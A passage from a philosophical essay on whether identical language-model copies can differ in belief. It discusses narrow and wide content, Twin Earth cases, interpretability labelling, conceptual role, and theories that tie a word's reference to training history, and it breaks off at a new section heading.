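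Egan agrees that scientists use their knowledge of the environment to discover how a mechanism works, and that they have to mention the environment to explain why the mechanism is useful. But she denies that explaining its usefulness is the main aim of a computational theory. Her opponents disagree with her about what the theory should explain. According to *In Defense of Narrow Mindedness*, Lawrence Shapiro takes the task of the visual system to be finding the shapes and locations of objects, while Christopher Peacocke holds that psychology has to explain people's contentful states as well as their behaviour.

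However, the "why" part shows only that a full explanation of vision mentions shadows and surfaces. Burge also needs it to show that a visual state in the world with shadows belongs to a different psychological kind from its duplicate in the world without them. *Marr's Theory of Vision and the Argument from Success* likewise grants that Burge's account captures something important about Marr's theory but calls it "misleadingly incomplete". Egan expects psychology to be individualistic in its theories of the mechanism behind an ability, but she doesn't extend this expectation to theories of how people behave in a particular environment, such as those in social psychology.

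### Could surroundings change the computation?

Egan's reading assumes that duplicates compute the same functions in any environment. Burge has argued that a change in content may change which computation a system performs, though most philosophers reject this, according to Oron Shagrir's *Content, Computation and Externalism*.

Egan's argument for the majority view starts from what a symbol is. In a computer, a rule groups physical states into symbols, so that any voltage above a certain level, for instance, counts as a 1. A rule that fits one machine also fits its duplicate, so any reason to say that one is performing a certain computation is equally a reason to say that the other is.

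But several rules may fit the same machine, as Shagrir illustrates with electronic gates. Suppose a gate has two inputs, each of which can have a low, medium or high voltage. Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. If only a high voltage counts as 1, the gate computes AND, since its output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. If a medium voltage also counts as 1, the gate computes OR, since its output is 1 whenever at least one input is 1.

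Suppose two buildings have identical gates of this kind in their fire alarms. In each building, two smoke detectors each send the gate a high voltage if they detect smoke and a low one if they don't. The first building's bell rings only when the gate's output is high, so it rings when both detectors have found smoke. The second building's bell also rings when the output is medium, so one detector is enough. It is natural to say that the gate in the first building computes AND and the gate in the second computes OR.

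Shagrir thinks that content determines which of the available computations a system is performing. Gualtiero Piccinini agrees that the system's surroundings can matter but denies that content must play a role. In the fire alarms, the voltage at which each bell rings seems to determine which computation its gate performs, whatever the voltages represent. Egan's argument suggests instead that each gate computes both functions and only the bells differ. On that view the gates are alike, but describing the second alarm's gate as an OR still helps explain why that alarm went off when only one detector had found smoke.

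Including the bell in the system would remove the disagreement, because the two alarms would no longer be duplicates. If Piccinini is right, this kind of dependence on surroundings gives little support to anti-individualism about belief, because it can occur in systems whose states have no content.

The problem hardly arises for the arithmetic inside a language model. The parts of a chip are connected, and each treats voltages above a certain level as a 1, so the machine itself determines how voltages are grouped. But the arithmetic produces token numbers, and nothing in the network converts those numbers into words.

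### Three tokens and two tables

A model with a vocabulary of three tokens is small enough to work through completely. Call the tokens 0, 1 and 2. The model looks only at the latest token and gives every possible next token a score. Its weights are these nine scores:

| Latest token | Score for 0 | Score for 1 | Score for 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

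If sᵢ is the score for token i, the probability of that token is

P(i) = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₀) + e^(s₁) + e^(s₂)).

A technician enters the number 0. The scores are 0, 3 and 1, so the probabilities are 4.2% for token 0, 84.4% for token 1 and 11.4% for token 2. The program takes the most probable token, which is 1. The scores are now 1, 0 and 3, which makes token 2 the most probable at 84.4%. The program takes it and stops, leaving the sequence 0, 1, 2.

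To print the sequence, the program looks up each number in a table. Here are two tables it might use:

| Token | Table A | Table B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | foxes | hens |
| 1 | eat | eat |
| 2 | hens | foxes |

It prints the true sentence "foxes eat hens" with table A and the false sentence "hens eat foxes" with table B. The nine weights, the scores and the probabilities are the same in both runs.

It matters that the technician entered a number. If she had typed "foxes", and the program had used the same table to read her input, table A would have turned the word into 0 and table B into 2. With table B, the sequence would then have been 2, 0, 1, which prints as "foxes hens eat". The activations would also have differed, so this would not have been a case of internal duplicates.

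The printed sentences have different contents, but nothing in the network accounts for the difference, so it would be a mistake to infer that the network had two different beliefs. Egan illustrates this with telephone answering machines. A company builds one for single people that answers, "I love you. Please leave a message." It sells an identical machine to the Isle of View Hotel, where the greeting is "Isle of View. Please leave a message." The two greetings sound the same. A linguist would count them as different messages, but it doesn't follow that the machines are in different states. To establish that, one would have to show that a difference inside the machines explains the messages better than the difference between their owners does. Likewise, in the case of the foxes and hens, the tables explain the whole difference.

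Individualists can count the table as part of the system or leave it out, as they can with an agent's memory file. The networks alone output the same numbers. The whole programs print different text, but they also contain different tables. The example seems to refute individualism only if we treat the network as the system and the printed sentence as its output.

The Earth and Twin Earth models can't be dealt with in this way. Their tables and everything they print match, so extending the boundary to include the table still leaves them exactly alike, and the only remaining difference is in the rivers.

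If engineers trained the network using table A and the technician switched to table B afterwards, it seems more accurate to say that the program is misprinting "foxes eat hens" than that it is making a false claim about hens. This judgement treats table A as the right one, but the nine weights can't support it, since training on "hens eat foxes" with table B would have presented the network with the same numbers. In a real model, with tens of thousands of tokens, nearly any reshuffled table would turn the output into nonsense, so we would notice that the table was wrong without knowing anything about the training. But that only shows which tables produce readable English, and two different tables could in principle both do so.

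### Labelling what is inside a network

Interpretability researchers try to explain what a neural network does by what happens inside it. They often label a unit or a pattern of activations with a word such as "cat", so they have to decide what that unit or pattern represents. Chalmers finds that many philosophical theories of content appeal to information, to use, or to both. Information principles concern what brings a state about, and they hold that the state represents whatever it correlates with under the relevant conditions. According to a use principle, a state represents something if it leads to further processing and behaviour directed at that thing.

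Researchers apply both ideas, usually without mentioning the philosophy. To find out what information a unit carries, they run the network on many inputs and see which ones activate the unit. A more elaborate method is to train a probe, a small classifier that reads a property off the activations. To find out how the network uses the unit, they change its activity and see how the output changes. Chalmers describes an experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues in which a model continued "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The researchers disrupted the activations for the tower's name until the answer changed, then restored the original activations one place at a time to see which ones brought "Paris" back. Chalmers notes that this method relies almost entirely on use.

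Correlation alone doesn't settle what a state represents. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, discuss cells in the brain's visual cortex that respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. Such a cell carries information about an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and a small piece of texture. If carrying information is enough for representation, the cell represents all three at once. Mistakes are also hard to explain on this view. A person who puts on glasses that reverse the image will reach to the wrong side, although her visual states carry just as much information as before.

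Fodor raised a similar problem. Suppose a horse in bad light activates the state that dogs usually activate. We need a reason to say that the state represents dogs and was wrong this time, rather than that it represents dogs-or-horses-in-bad-light and was right. Researchers have found that large AI models of different designs tend to agree about which inputs are similar, and some conclude that the models are all coming to represent the same reality. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, use Fodor's problem to criticise this popular claim. They argue that we can't infer from such agreement what any of the models represents. They also cite Gröger and colleagues, who found that larger models offer more opportunities for accidental correlations, and that much of the reported agreement disappeared after correcting for this.

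Researchers can narrow down what a state represents by looking at how the network uses it. If a unit responds equally to edges and to textures, but later layers use it only to separate objects, there is some reason to call it a boundary detector. This is close to Segal's idea that the next stage of processing constrains what a state represents.

To see where facts from outside the model come in, suppose that a researcher wants to label one unit in a model that describes photographs:

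| What the researcher does | What she needs from outside the model |
|---|---|
| Sorts photographs into those with cats and those without | Knowledge of which photographs show cats |
| Runs the model and finds a unit that is more active for the cat photographs | Nothing further |
| Increases the unit's activity and records how the token probabilities change | Nothing further |
| Finds that the model now talks about cats | The token table and a knowledge of English |
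| Labels the unit "cat" | A view about which correlations and uses matter |

If another planet had a different species that looked exactly like cats in photographs, a researcher there could run the same model on the same pixels. The same unit would become active, and increasing its activity would change the token probabilities in the same way. But she would label the unit with her word for the local species. An information principle supports different labels on the two planets, and so does a use principle that describes the output by the animals it is about. A use principle that describes the output only by token numbers supports the same description on both planets, but that description doesn't mention animals.

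So the label is wide, but whether the explanation is also wide depends on what the researcher wants to explain. If she wants to know why these pixels led to that token, she can trace the arithmetic without asking which animals the pixels show, as an engineer could with the copies that printed "water". "Cat" is then a convenient name for one step of the calculation, much as Egan's account would suggest. If she wants to know why the model describes photographs correctly, she has to mention the animals photographed, just as Marr and Hildreth had to mention surfaces and shadows to explain why their filter is good at finding edges.

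Chalmers leaves room for both kinds of explanation. In his description of the project, an interpreter works out a system's attitudes from its computational facts, which include its history, "plus relevant environmental facts". He doesn't settle which environmental facts are relevant, and the choice can affect a unit's label. If developers trained the photograph model on cats and someone then installed it in a fox sanctuary, the unit might respond mostly to foxes at dusk. Its correlations during training would support the label "cat", while its present correlations would support "fox".

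An engineer at one of the two hospitals would face this kind of choice. Suppose she finds a pattern of activations that occurs whenever the notes report an allergy to penicillin. She could label it "the patient is allergic" or "the notes say that the patient is allergic". The pattern correlates more closely with the notes than with the allergy, because it also occurs in the second hospital, where the patient has no allergies. But the model then advises against giving the patient penicillin, which gives some support to the label about the patient, because that advice makes sense only as a response to an allergy. The pattern is accurate in both hospitals if she chooses the label about the notes, but only in the first if she chooses the label about the patient.

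## Whether duplicates share a narrower kind of content

Perhaps we can describe duplicates both by what they share and by their surroundings, because a belief could have two contents. Adam believes that there is water nearby and his counterpart believes that there is twater nearby, so the wide contents of their beliefs differ. But both men pick up a bucket and walk to the river, and some philosophers explain this by a narrow content that their beliefs share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* presents the idea as a compromise. Burge and Robert Stalnaker see little use for narrow content, while Gabriel Segal thinks that ordinary content is narrow already.

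Segal argues from concepts of things that don't exist. Chemists once explained burning by a substance called phlogiston. Phlogiston doesn't exist, so it can't have given their concept its content in the way that H₂O supposedly does for "water". Yet they reasoned with the concept, and it helps to explain what they did. If a concept that refers to nothing can explain behaviour, perhaps the concept of water explains behaviour in the same way.

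The case of Pierre, who doesn't realise that Londres is London, gives a different reason to posit narrow content. In Kripke's original version, Pierre accepts the French sentence "Londres est jolie" but denies in English that London is pretty. The wide contents of his beliefs contradict each other, but he has not reasoned badly, and reflection alone would not reveal the contradiction. We could explain this if his thoughts about "Londres" and "London" had different narrow contents.

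So a theory of narrow content has to assign the same content to Adam and his counterpart, even though they are thinking about different liquids, and two different contents to Pierre, even though he is thinking about one city.

### Fodor's function

In *Psychosemantics*, Fodor proposed that a narrow content is a function from contexts to wide contents. (Stephen White had published a similar idea in 1982.) For a given internal state,

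N(c) = the wide content that the state has in context c.

Adam's thought "there is water in the ocean" has a wide content about H₂O if his context is Earth and about XYZ if his context is Twin Earth. His counterpart's thought has the same function from contexts to wide contents, so the two thoughts share a narrow content.

The context has to include the place where the thinker acquired the concept as well as the place where he is now, because Adam's word "water" would not change its reference as soon as he landed on Twin Earth. White kept the two apart. For a language model, they correspond to the training context and the deployment context, so we can write

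N(training context, deployment context) = wide content.

If Burge is right about travellers, the function yields a false content when the model trained on Earth runs on Twin Earth and prints that the river outside is full of water. The model trained on Twin Earth has the same function, but the content is true when Twin Earth is both the training and the deployment context. The two hospital copies also share a function and differ only in their deployment context.

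Fodor himself worried that a function like this might not deserve the name "content". Suppose that Adam and his counterpart each think "Lake Superior is full of water" about a lake that is full of XYZ. Adam's thought is false and his counterpart's is true, but what they share is neither true nor false until someone supplies a context. It can still be a useful property, just as mass is useful because it determines what an object would weigh on each planet, even though mass isn't a weight. But the function does little to explain behaviour, because it doesn't describe how the system works. As the encyclopedia points out, any function from contexts to contents seems to qualify as narrow content, including ones that no mind could compute, so we may be more interested in the algorithm that computes the function.

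The shared content is also hard to state. The English word "water" has a wide content, so an English sentence that uses it can't express the narrow one. Stich and Valerie Walker suggested putting the sentence in brackets, so that "[there is water in the ocean]" covers everyone who believes that there is water in the ocean, and all their duplicates. But this gives Adam, who knows no chemistry, the same narrow content as an expert chemist, since both believe this. It would also fail to distinguish Pierre's two ways of thinking about London.

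By the mid-1990s, in *The Elm and the Expert*, Fodor no longer thought that psychology needed narrow content. He argued that psychologists can ignore Twin Earth because, as far as we know, the laws of nature don't allow a liquid that behaves just like water but isn't H₂O. He treated cases like Pierre's as accidents, which a science may leave as exceptions to its laws. If he was right, nobody will ever have a pair of models trained on matching texts about H₂O and XYZ. But two hospitals can run the same model file, and we still need a way to describe what those copies have in common.

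### Three worlds and a diagonal

We can use a device that Stalnaker invented for another purpose to derive something true or false from Fodor's function. For example, one language model file could exist in three possible worlds. In each world, engineers trained the model on text with no chemistry in it and are now running it.

- In world 1, the clear, drinkable liquid that people call "water" is H₂O, and it fills the oceans.
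- In world 2, the liquid is XYZ, and it fills the oceans.
- In world 3, the liquid is H₂O, but it is only in the lakes. The oceans are full of oil.

The model prints "There is water in the ocean." Each row of the table gives the sentence the meaning it has for the model in one world, and each column shows whether the sentence, with that meaning, is true in a given world.

| World the model inhabits | Judged at world 1 | Judged at world 2 | Judged at world 3 |
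|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 ("water" stands for H₂O) | **true** | false | false |
| World 2 ("water" stands for XYZ) | false | **true** | false |
| World 3 ("water" stands for H₂O) | true | false | **false** |

A row gives the wide content. Rows 1 and 3 are the same, because "water" stands for H₂O in both worlds, and row 2 is different. The diagonal, in bold, gives the truth value of the sentence in each world when the model inhabits that world. If N(w)(v) is the truth value at world v of the content that the state has in world w, then

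D(w) = N(w)(w).

The values on the diagonal are true, true, false, whichever world the model is in. Unlike Fodor's function, the diagonal divides the worlds into those where the claim holds and those where it doesn't. It leaves open whether the liquid is H₂O or XYZ but rules out oceans of oil. In English, it is roughly "the liquid that people around here call 'water' is in the ocean".

To fill in the table, we had to assume that the model would be in the same internal state in all three worlds. (In world 3, this means that the writers of the training text were wrong about their own oceans, since otherwise the text would have been different.) Ned Block and Stalnaker ask what must stay the same as we move a thinker from world to world. If only the shape of a mental symbol has to stay the same, there will be a world without any watery liquid in which Adam's symbol for "water is wet" happens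 to mean that dogs have fur. Dogs do have fur there, so the diagonal would count his thought as true in that world. If the wide content has to stay the same, the diagonal comes out false on Twin Earth, which defeats its purpose. And if the narrow content has to stay the same, we need to know it before we can use the table to find it.

If we kept all of a language model's weights and activations the same, the symbol for "water" would keep its connections with the symbols for "rain" and "thirst". It would then be much harder to read it as a symbol for dogs, though someone could still do so by reinterpreting all the symbols together, as with foxes and hens in the two token tables. So the whole file limits what its parts could mean but may not determine exactly what they mean.

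### The scenarios a thought leaves open

Chalmers's account produces a similar division of worlds without having to put the thinker in each of them. Even two of its critics, Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne (2021), in *Reply to Speaks*, write that people widely regard his programme as "the best hope for narrow content". A scenario, in his sense, is a complete way that things might be, so far as anyone could tell by reasoning alone, without experience. To find the narrow content of a thought T, we suppose of each scenario that it is actual and ask whether we should then accept T:

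narrow content of T = {s : if s is actual, one should accept T}.

If you learned that the liquid in the lakes and oceans had been XYZ all along, you would conclude that water was XYZ, not that there was no water in the ocean. So the thought "there is water in the ocean" is true in both the H₂O scenario and the XYZ scenario, while the thought "water is H₂O" is true only in the first. These results depend on asking what *is* the case if the liquid is XYZ. If we instead took it for granted that our own liquid is H₂O and asked whether there *would have been* water in the ocean if it had contained XYZ, Putnam's answer would be no.

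A scenario need not contain the thinker, so a thought such as "someone is thinking" can be false in a world without minds, as it should be. The diagonal is undefined at such a world, because the thought doesn't occur there.

Chalmers needs to describe scenarios without using words like "water", whose reference depends on the surroundings. His critics doubt that enough neutral words exist. They also ask how the account applies to animals, which can't consider hypotheses.

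A language model can respond to a hypothesis in its prompt, so a researcher might ask it whether water would be XYZ if the rivers turned out to contain XYZ. The reply would be weak evidence about the model's narrow content. The new prompt changes the model's activations, and a current model's training text probably includes philosophers' discussions of Twin Earth, which it may only be repeating. Chalmers also defines narrow content by what one *should* conclude, while the experiment shows only what the model does conclude.

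### Two identical thoughts in one head

In *Précis of narrow content*, Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne (2020) summarise their 2018 book, in which they attack all these proposals together. They call a way of assigning contents narrow if it gives the same content to any two thoughts that are qualitatively alike, both in themselves and in how they relate to the rest of the thinker's inner life. Giving every thought the same content would meet this condition, so they ask whether a narrow assignment can also give each thought a content that, together with the circumstances in which the thought occurs, yields its actual truth value.

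We have to assess a narrow content relative to a thinker and a time as well as a world. Varnsen thinks "I am in room 250", and he is. His duplicate in an identical office in the same world has a thought with the same narrow content, but is in room 251, so the content's truth depends on who is thinking it. We need a time because of cases like Loop Lady, whose inner life repeats itself exactly. Her thought may be true the first time and false the next.

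Their main character is Mirror Man, the two halves of whose brain are mirror images. He seems to see the philosopher Kit Fine on either side of him. One half of his brain thinks "Kit is human" about the figure on the left, and the other half has a matching thought about the figure on the right. One figure is Fine and the other is a waxwork. The argument then runs:

1. The two thoughts are qualitatively alike, so a narrow assignment gives them the same content.
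2. They occur in the same world, in the same thinker and at the same time.
3. So, if these are the only circumstances that matter, they have the same truth value.
4. But one thought is true and the other is false.

We could add the thought itself to the list of circumstances. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne agree that this blocks the counterexamples, but they think it makes it too easy to assign thoughts the right truth values. We could give every thought the same content and attribute any difference in truth value to which thought it was.

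Nobody has a perfectly symmetrical brain, but a computer can come close to Mirror Man. Suppose the two hospitals send their identical notes to one server, which runs both requests through the same weights at the same time. The chips then hold two matching sets of activations for "the patient in bed 4 is allergic", but one reply is true and the other is false. It seems natural to count two thinkers, one for each conversation, and to say that each has its own bed 4. Anandi Hattiangadi makes the same suggestion about the halves of Mirror Man's brain. According to the encyclopedia, Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne have other examples that are harder to dismiss.

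Sarah Sawyer has also argued that no workable notion of narrow content exists, but she rejects their argument. In *The nature of content* (2020), she objects that they fail to distinguish thoughts that depend on words like "I" and "that" from thoughts that don't. Her complaint seems fair about the office and the server, because such cases show that duplicates can think about different rooms or patients, which individualists have always been able to accept. Jackson and Stoljar, in *Reflections on Mirror Man*, distinguish five ways of interpreting the story and argue that none of them refutes internalism.

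Jerzak (2020), in *Review of Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne's Narrow Content*, questions whether we can pick out one thought in each half of a brain. Stalnaker thinks that we ascribe beliefs to a whole agent to explain and predict its behaviour, and that nothing in the head has to be "the belief" with a particular content. On this view, we should ask what Mirror Man as a whole believes. Jerzak complains that the book largely neglects the role of content in predicting behaviour, although many people are drawn to internalism because the two Oscars would act alike. Alex Byrne also prefers to assign contents to whole agents, but he concludes in *Comment on Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne, Narrow Content* (2020) that a more traditional framework strengthens the case against internalism. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne (2021), in *Reply to Byrne*, answer that a framework of individual thoughts suits what internalists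 usually want.

In his review of *Narrow Content*, Chalmers accepts that Mirror Man refutes accounts that use only a world, a thinker and a time, but denies that this is a victory for externalism. He imagines a symmetrical thinker in a symmetrical galaxy, looking at two matching people. Someone outside the galaxy is observing one of them, and nobody is observing the other. The thinker has two thoughts "Kit is being observed", one about each person. The thoughts are alike in every quality found in the galaxy, but one is true and the other false. It would be silly to infer that their meaning depends on something outside the galaxy. Chalmers concludes that content depends on particular things as well as on qualities, and that those things can be in the head. The content of one of Mirror Man's thoughts might be that whatever is causing *this very experience* is human.

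On this defence, Adam and his counterpart don't share a content, because each man's content includes his own experience, and the two experiences are distinct, however similar. Chalmers accepts this and describes such views as "internalist enough to be interesting". That description is fair, since neither the liquids nor the neighbours help to fix the content. But narrow content was supposed to be something that duplicates have in common, and here they share only a pattern, which each man's own experience completes. That may be enough to explain why they behave alike, just as two people who each think "I have a headache" share a pattern of this kind and both reach for the aspirin.

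### Conceptual role

Block looked for narrow content in how a thinker uses a symbol. In a 1986 paper, he described a symbol's conceptual role as its causal role in reasoning and deliberation, including how it combines with other symbols to connect sensory input with behavior. This role excludes causal relations that play no part in inference, decision-making or similar processes.

The idea is easiest to see with a logical word. Suppose that a thinker has a mental symbol \* and tends to do three things:

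- If she believes P and believes Q, she comes to believe P\*Q.
- If she believes P\*Q, she comes to believe P.
- If she believes P\*Q, she comes to believe Q.

We can reasonably conclude that \* means "and". Her surroundings don't seem to matter, and any duplicate of her will use the symbol the same way.

Chalmers's 2025 paper mentions that Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill apply this approach to language models in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022). They propose that a model's words can have meaning because of how its internal states relate to one another, even if nothing connects the words directly with things in the world. "And" is a good candidate for a word with this kind of meaning. If the notes record that a patient is diabetic and also that she is allergic to penicillin, a competent model will agree that she is diabetic and allergic. If told that she is diabetic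 and allergic, it will agree with each half. Chalmers thinks that use-based theories also handle abstract concepts such as addition and democracy better than information-based theories do.

Mistakes raise a difficulty even for "and". In a long conversation, a model may lose track of half of what it was told. A description of what it does would include these lapses, but we don't want to say that its word "and" means something slightly different from ours. The rules of logic state which inferences are correct, and it isn't clear how to derive such a standard from the habits of a model that sometimes fails to meet it.

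Conceptual role is harder to apply to "water" than to "and". Seeing a river activates a person's concept of water, and the concept helps explain why she goes to the tap when she is thirsty. In a model that handles only text, the corresponding symbol is connected to the words "thirst" and "river" but not to thirst or rivers, so its role can't completely match the human one. Two copies of the model do match each other, so the Earth model and the Twin Earth model share a description in terms of conceptual role, but that description doesn't specify what would make their sentences true. A large model's connections are far richer than those of the three-token network and rule out most silly readings, but H₂O and XYZ fit them equally well. Block asked whether narrow content is "really content", and left open whether conceptual role is a kind of content or only helps to determine content.

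*Reply to Pietroski* (Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne 2021) argues that giving up truth conditions doesn't solve the problem raised by Mirror Man either. In their summary, Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne had pointed out that Mirror Man's thought about the left-hand figure has a close logical connection with itself but no such connection with his thought about the right-hand figure. The two thoughts have matching roles, so their roles can't explain why inferring one from the other would be a mistake.

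Conceptual roles also make it hard to explain how thinkers who aren't duplicates share content. Hardly any two people draw all the same inferences about water, so if every inference is part of the role, hardly any two share the concept, and someone who learns a new fact about water changes what she means by the word. Psychologists could use such contents to explain why Adam and his counterpart behave alike, but not to state generalizations that cover both Adam and his brother.

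This problem is mild among conversations that run on the same language model, because thousands of them can share one set of weights and so have exactly the same dispositions to infer. It becomes severe when the weights change. Suppose the developers train the hospital model a little further on a new leaflet about antibiotics. Many weights shift slightly, and so do the connections between "penicillin" and other words. If narrow content is the exact role, all the model's concepts may have changed, although it gives nearly all the same answers as before. An engineer will want to say that the old and new versions share most of their beliefs, so she needs to compare roles by similarity rather than identity. She then has to decide which similarities matter, and Stich argued that the answer depends on who is asking and why.

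Differences in role better explain cases like Pierre's. Chalmers mentions evidence that a language model handled "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately. If so, the words had different roles inside the model although they stand for the same food. The model might then connect a fact with one word but not the other, much as Pierre does with his two names for London.

### Keeping a record of a model's thoughts

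Chalmers would like researchers to build what he calls a thought logger, a program that lists another system's goals and judgements as they occur. His sample entries for a chess program include the goal of winning the game and a judgement, held with 80% confidence, that moving the queen to a certain square will win it. He has three answers to the objection that, if content depends on the model's surroundings, a logger with access only to the model's mechanism can't identify what the model's thoughts are about.

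The logger could take facts about the environment as an extra input. At the hospitals, it would need the admissions register to identify the patient in bed 4. It would not need the patient's allergy tests, which bear on whether the judgement is true, not on whom it concerns. For "water", the input would have to specify which liquid the writers of the training text were drinking. Chalmers admits that it isn't obvious in advance how to specify the relevant facts, and that some of them may be unknown.

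Alternatively, the logger could record only narrow content, which he thinks may be enough for many purposes. The entry for both hospital copies would then be "the patient in bed 4 is allergic to penicillin", without identifying the patient. That entry may be enough to explain why the model advised against penicillin.

His third answer is a mixture. The logger would use environmental facts where it has them and otherwise replace the word with a description, such as "the clear liquid around here" for "water". Such a description isn't perfectly narrow, because in a possible world where people use "liquid" for a very fine powder, a duplicate's thought would not be about a liquid. But the encyclopedia suggests that narrowness can come in degrees, depending on how far from the actual world we have to go to find a duplicate whose thought lacks the content. An engineer who never has to deal with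 speakers from the powder world can use "liquid" safely.

The description also has to suit the system. "The clear liquid around here" fits Adam, who knows no chemistry. It fits an expert chemist less well, because her thoughts about water are explicitly about H₂O. A duplicate of her on Twin Earth would also think of H₂O, and would be wrong about what comes out of the taps. Current language models resemble the chemist in this respect, because they were trained on a great deal of chemistry. A logger that replaced their word "water" with a description of how water looks would leave out part of what they represent.

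A log that recorded only narrow contents would lose more than that. It would have the same entry for the copy that is right about its patient and the copy that is wrong, so nobody could use it to tell which hospital had the problem. It would also leave out the difference between the two file-searching agents, only one of which knew its file was there.

Comparing logs would also be difficult. Suppose an auditor finds the entry "the patient in bed 4 is allergic" in a log from the first hospital and "the patient in bed 4 is not allergic" in a log from the second. The entries look contradictory but are about different people. She also finds that two systems in the first hospital have logged that "the patient in bed 4" is allergic and that "Mrs Ahmed" is not. Those entries look compatible, but Mrs Ahmed is the patient in bed 4, and the auditor will miss the disagreement unless she checks the admissions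 register.

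## Theories that tie a model's content to its training history

To find out what a model's word "water" is about, an auditor first has to know which facts outside the model matter. Several philosophers would look to the training context, either to what the writers of the training text were talking about or to what the training rewarded.

Once we know the weights and the text, the training context makes no difference to the next token, but it could still make a difference to content. With W for the weights, A for the activations and H for the training context, these philosophers hold that

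content = g(W, A, H).

An individualist could accept this formula if every training context that leads to the same weights also gives the same content. A theory that refutes individualism about belief has to allow two models with identical weights and activations to believe different things because their training contexts differed.

### How a name travels

Kripke explained how proper names refer by their history. Somebody names a baby, other people pick up the name, and speakers pass it along a chain that can last for centuries. A later speaker can refer to the person without having met him or knowing much about him. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that a language model's words may refer in the same way.

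Mandelkern and Linzen give the example of Luke, who is taking a logic class. He has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which credits Peano with proving in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. Kurt Gödel actually proved this. When Luke repeats the claim in a text message, he is wrong, because he is writing about Peano. If the name referred to whoever best fitted Luke's beliefs, it would refer to Gödel, and Luke would be right. Mandelkern and Linzen contrast Luke with ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell out the same sentence. Nothing connects the tracks with Peano, so the ants haven't said anything about him.

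A model might train on the sentence Luke read and print much the same thing. Sceptics object that the model has received only strings of characters, and that nobody can tell what characters stand for from their shape and order. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that these strings have a history, in that people used them to talk about Peano, whether or not the model could ever discover this. Luke hasn't discovered this history either, since he believes that his word "Peano" goes back to the man who proved the theorem.

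They claim only that such a history *may* be enough. That depends on whether a model belongs to a community of speakers in the right way, and they take its fairly normal conversation as some evidence that it does. They also describe Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and knows the world only through a screen of text that responds to his brainwaves. If Izzy learned to exchange messages, most people would presumably accept that his word "Peano" refers to Peano. This example is a good answer to the complaint that models are too isolated to refer, but it is weaker evidence that they do refer, because Izzy is human and we may be crediting him with intentions that a model lacks.

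This theory makes it easy to construct cases in which duplicate models differ in content. Suppose that in another possible world, the name "Peano" belonged to a different man, whose life left exactly the same written record. The training texts and the models' weights are the same in both worlds. Only one of the men was left-handed, but nobody wrote this down. If both models print "Peano was left-handed", the sentence is true in one world and false in the other, because the chains lead back to different men.

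### Water and oxygen

Ostertag, in *Language Models and Externalism* (2025), argues against what he calls naïve externalism, the view that a word's history is enough to make it refer. He doesn't claim that Mandelkern and Linzen endorse this view outright, but he thinks their optimism depends on it.

His objection concerns what it takes to explain something. Paresis is a disease that develops in about one in ten people with untreated syphilis. If John has paresis and José and Maryan don't, we can explain why John got it and they didn't by mentioning that only he had untreated syphilis. An explanation of why one thing happened and another didn't has to cite a difference between them. Ostertag applies this to two questions about the word "water":

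- Why does it refer to H₂O and not to XYZ? The history of the word on Earth involves H₂O but no XYZ, so there is a difference to cite.
- Why does it refer to H₂O and not to oxygen? Water contains oxygen, so whenever H₂O played a part in the word's history, oxygen did too. The history gives us no difference to cite.

The externalist could add that ordinary speakers defer to chemists, who apply "water" to pure H₂O and not to pure oxygen. But a chemist who asks for a glass of water will accept impure water. Even at work, chemists use the word less strictly when they want a warm bath for a flask than when they are measuring isotopes. The externalist would have to say which of these uses ordinary speakers defer to, and Ostertag doubts that anyone can do this without mentioning what speakers have in mind. Kripke himself thought that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same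 thing as the person they heard it from.

This shows that history is not enough for reference, but duplicates could still differ in what they refer to because of their histories. The question about the Earth model and the Twin Earth model is about H₂O and XYZ, and Ostertag thinks the externalist can answer it. If reference also requires something inside a model, then both models have it or neither does. If both have it, their different histories can still give their words different referents. If neither has it, their words don't refer to anything, so they don't differ in reference.

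### Whether a model needs intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models can't plausibly have these intentions.

In an example from Hattiangadi and Schoubye, Sita sees something in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and naturally takes her to mean that, in which case she is right. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said was false. If so, her intention settles what "bat" means here, even though her listeners understand her differently. They argue that the same applies to words that aren't ambiguous, because any string of sounds could belong to countless possible languages and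 it takes intentions to determine which one a speaker is using.

They allow for exceptions. If Sita overhears the sentence without knowing which kind of bat the speaker meant, she can still pass it on, and then the earlier speaker's intention determines what she has reported. But they think people rarely use ambiguous words this way.

Mandelkern and Linzen discuss a similar example, "Kim won't eat the kiwi", which could be about a fruit or a bird. They point to research on BERT, an earlier language model, in which the vectors for an ambiguous word form a separate cluster for each sense. The model's activations may therefore show which sense is meant. They also think the intention needed to refer can be very modest. A child can refer to things long before she can explain what a speech community is, and she may need only an implicit aim to use words as the people around her do. Mandelkern and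 Linzen leave open whether models have even this aim.

The clusters show that a model keeps two uses of "kiwi" apart, but not that either use is about birds. The model's training history could make one of them about birds, since its cluster formed from sentences that people wrote about birds. On this account, the activations select a sense and the training context gives that sense its referent. Duplicates always select the same sense, so any difference in what they refer to has to come from the training context. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can object that a cluster of vectors isn't an intention. It isn't, but Sita has an intention, so her case doesn't show that one is necessary.

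If neither the Earth model nor the Twin Earth model means anything by "water", then they don't mean different things by it. This is consistent with individualism but gives it little support, because two things that have no beliefs, such as two stones, can't differ in belief.

### From a word that refers to a belief

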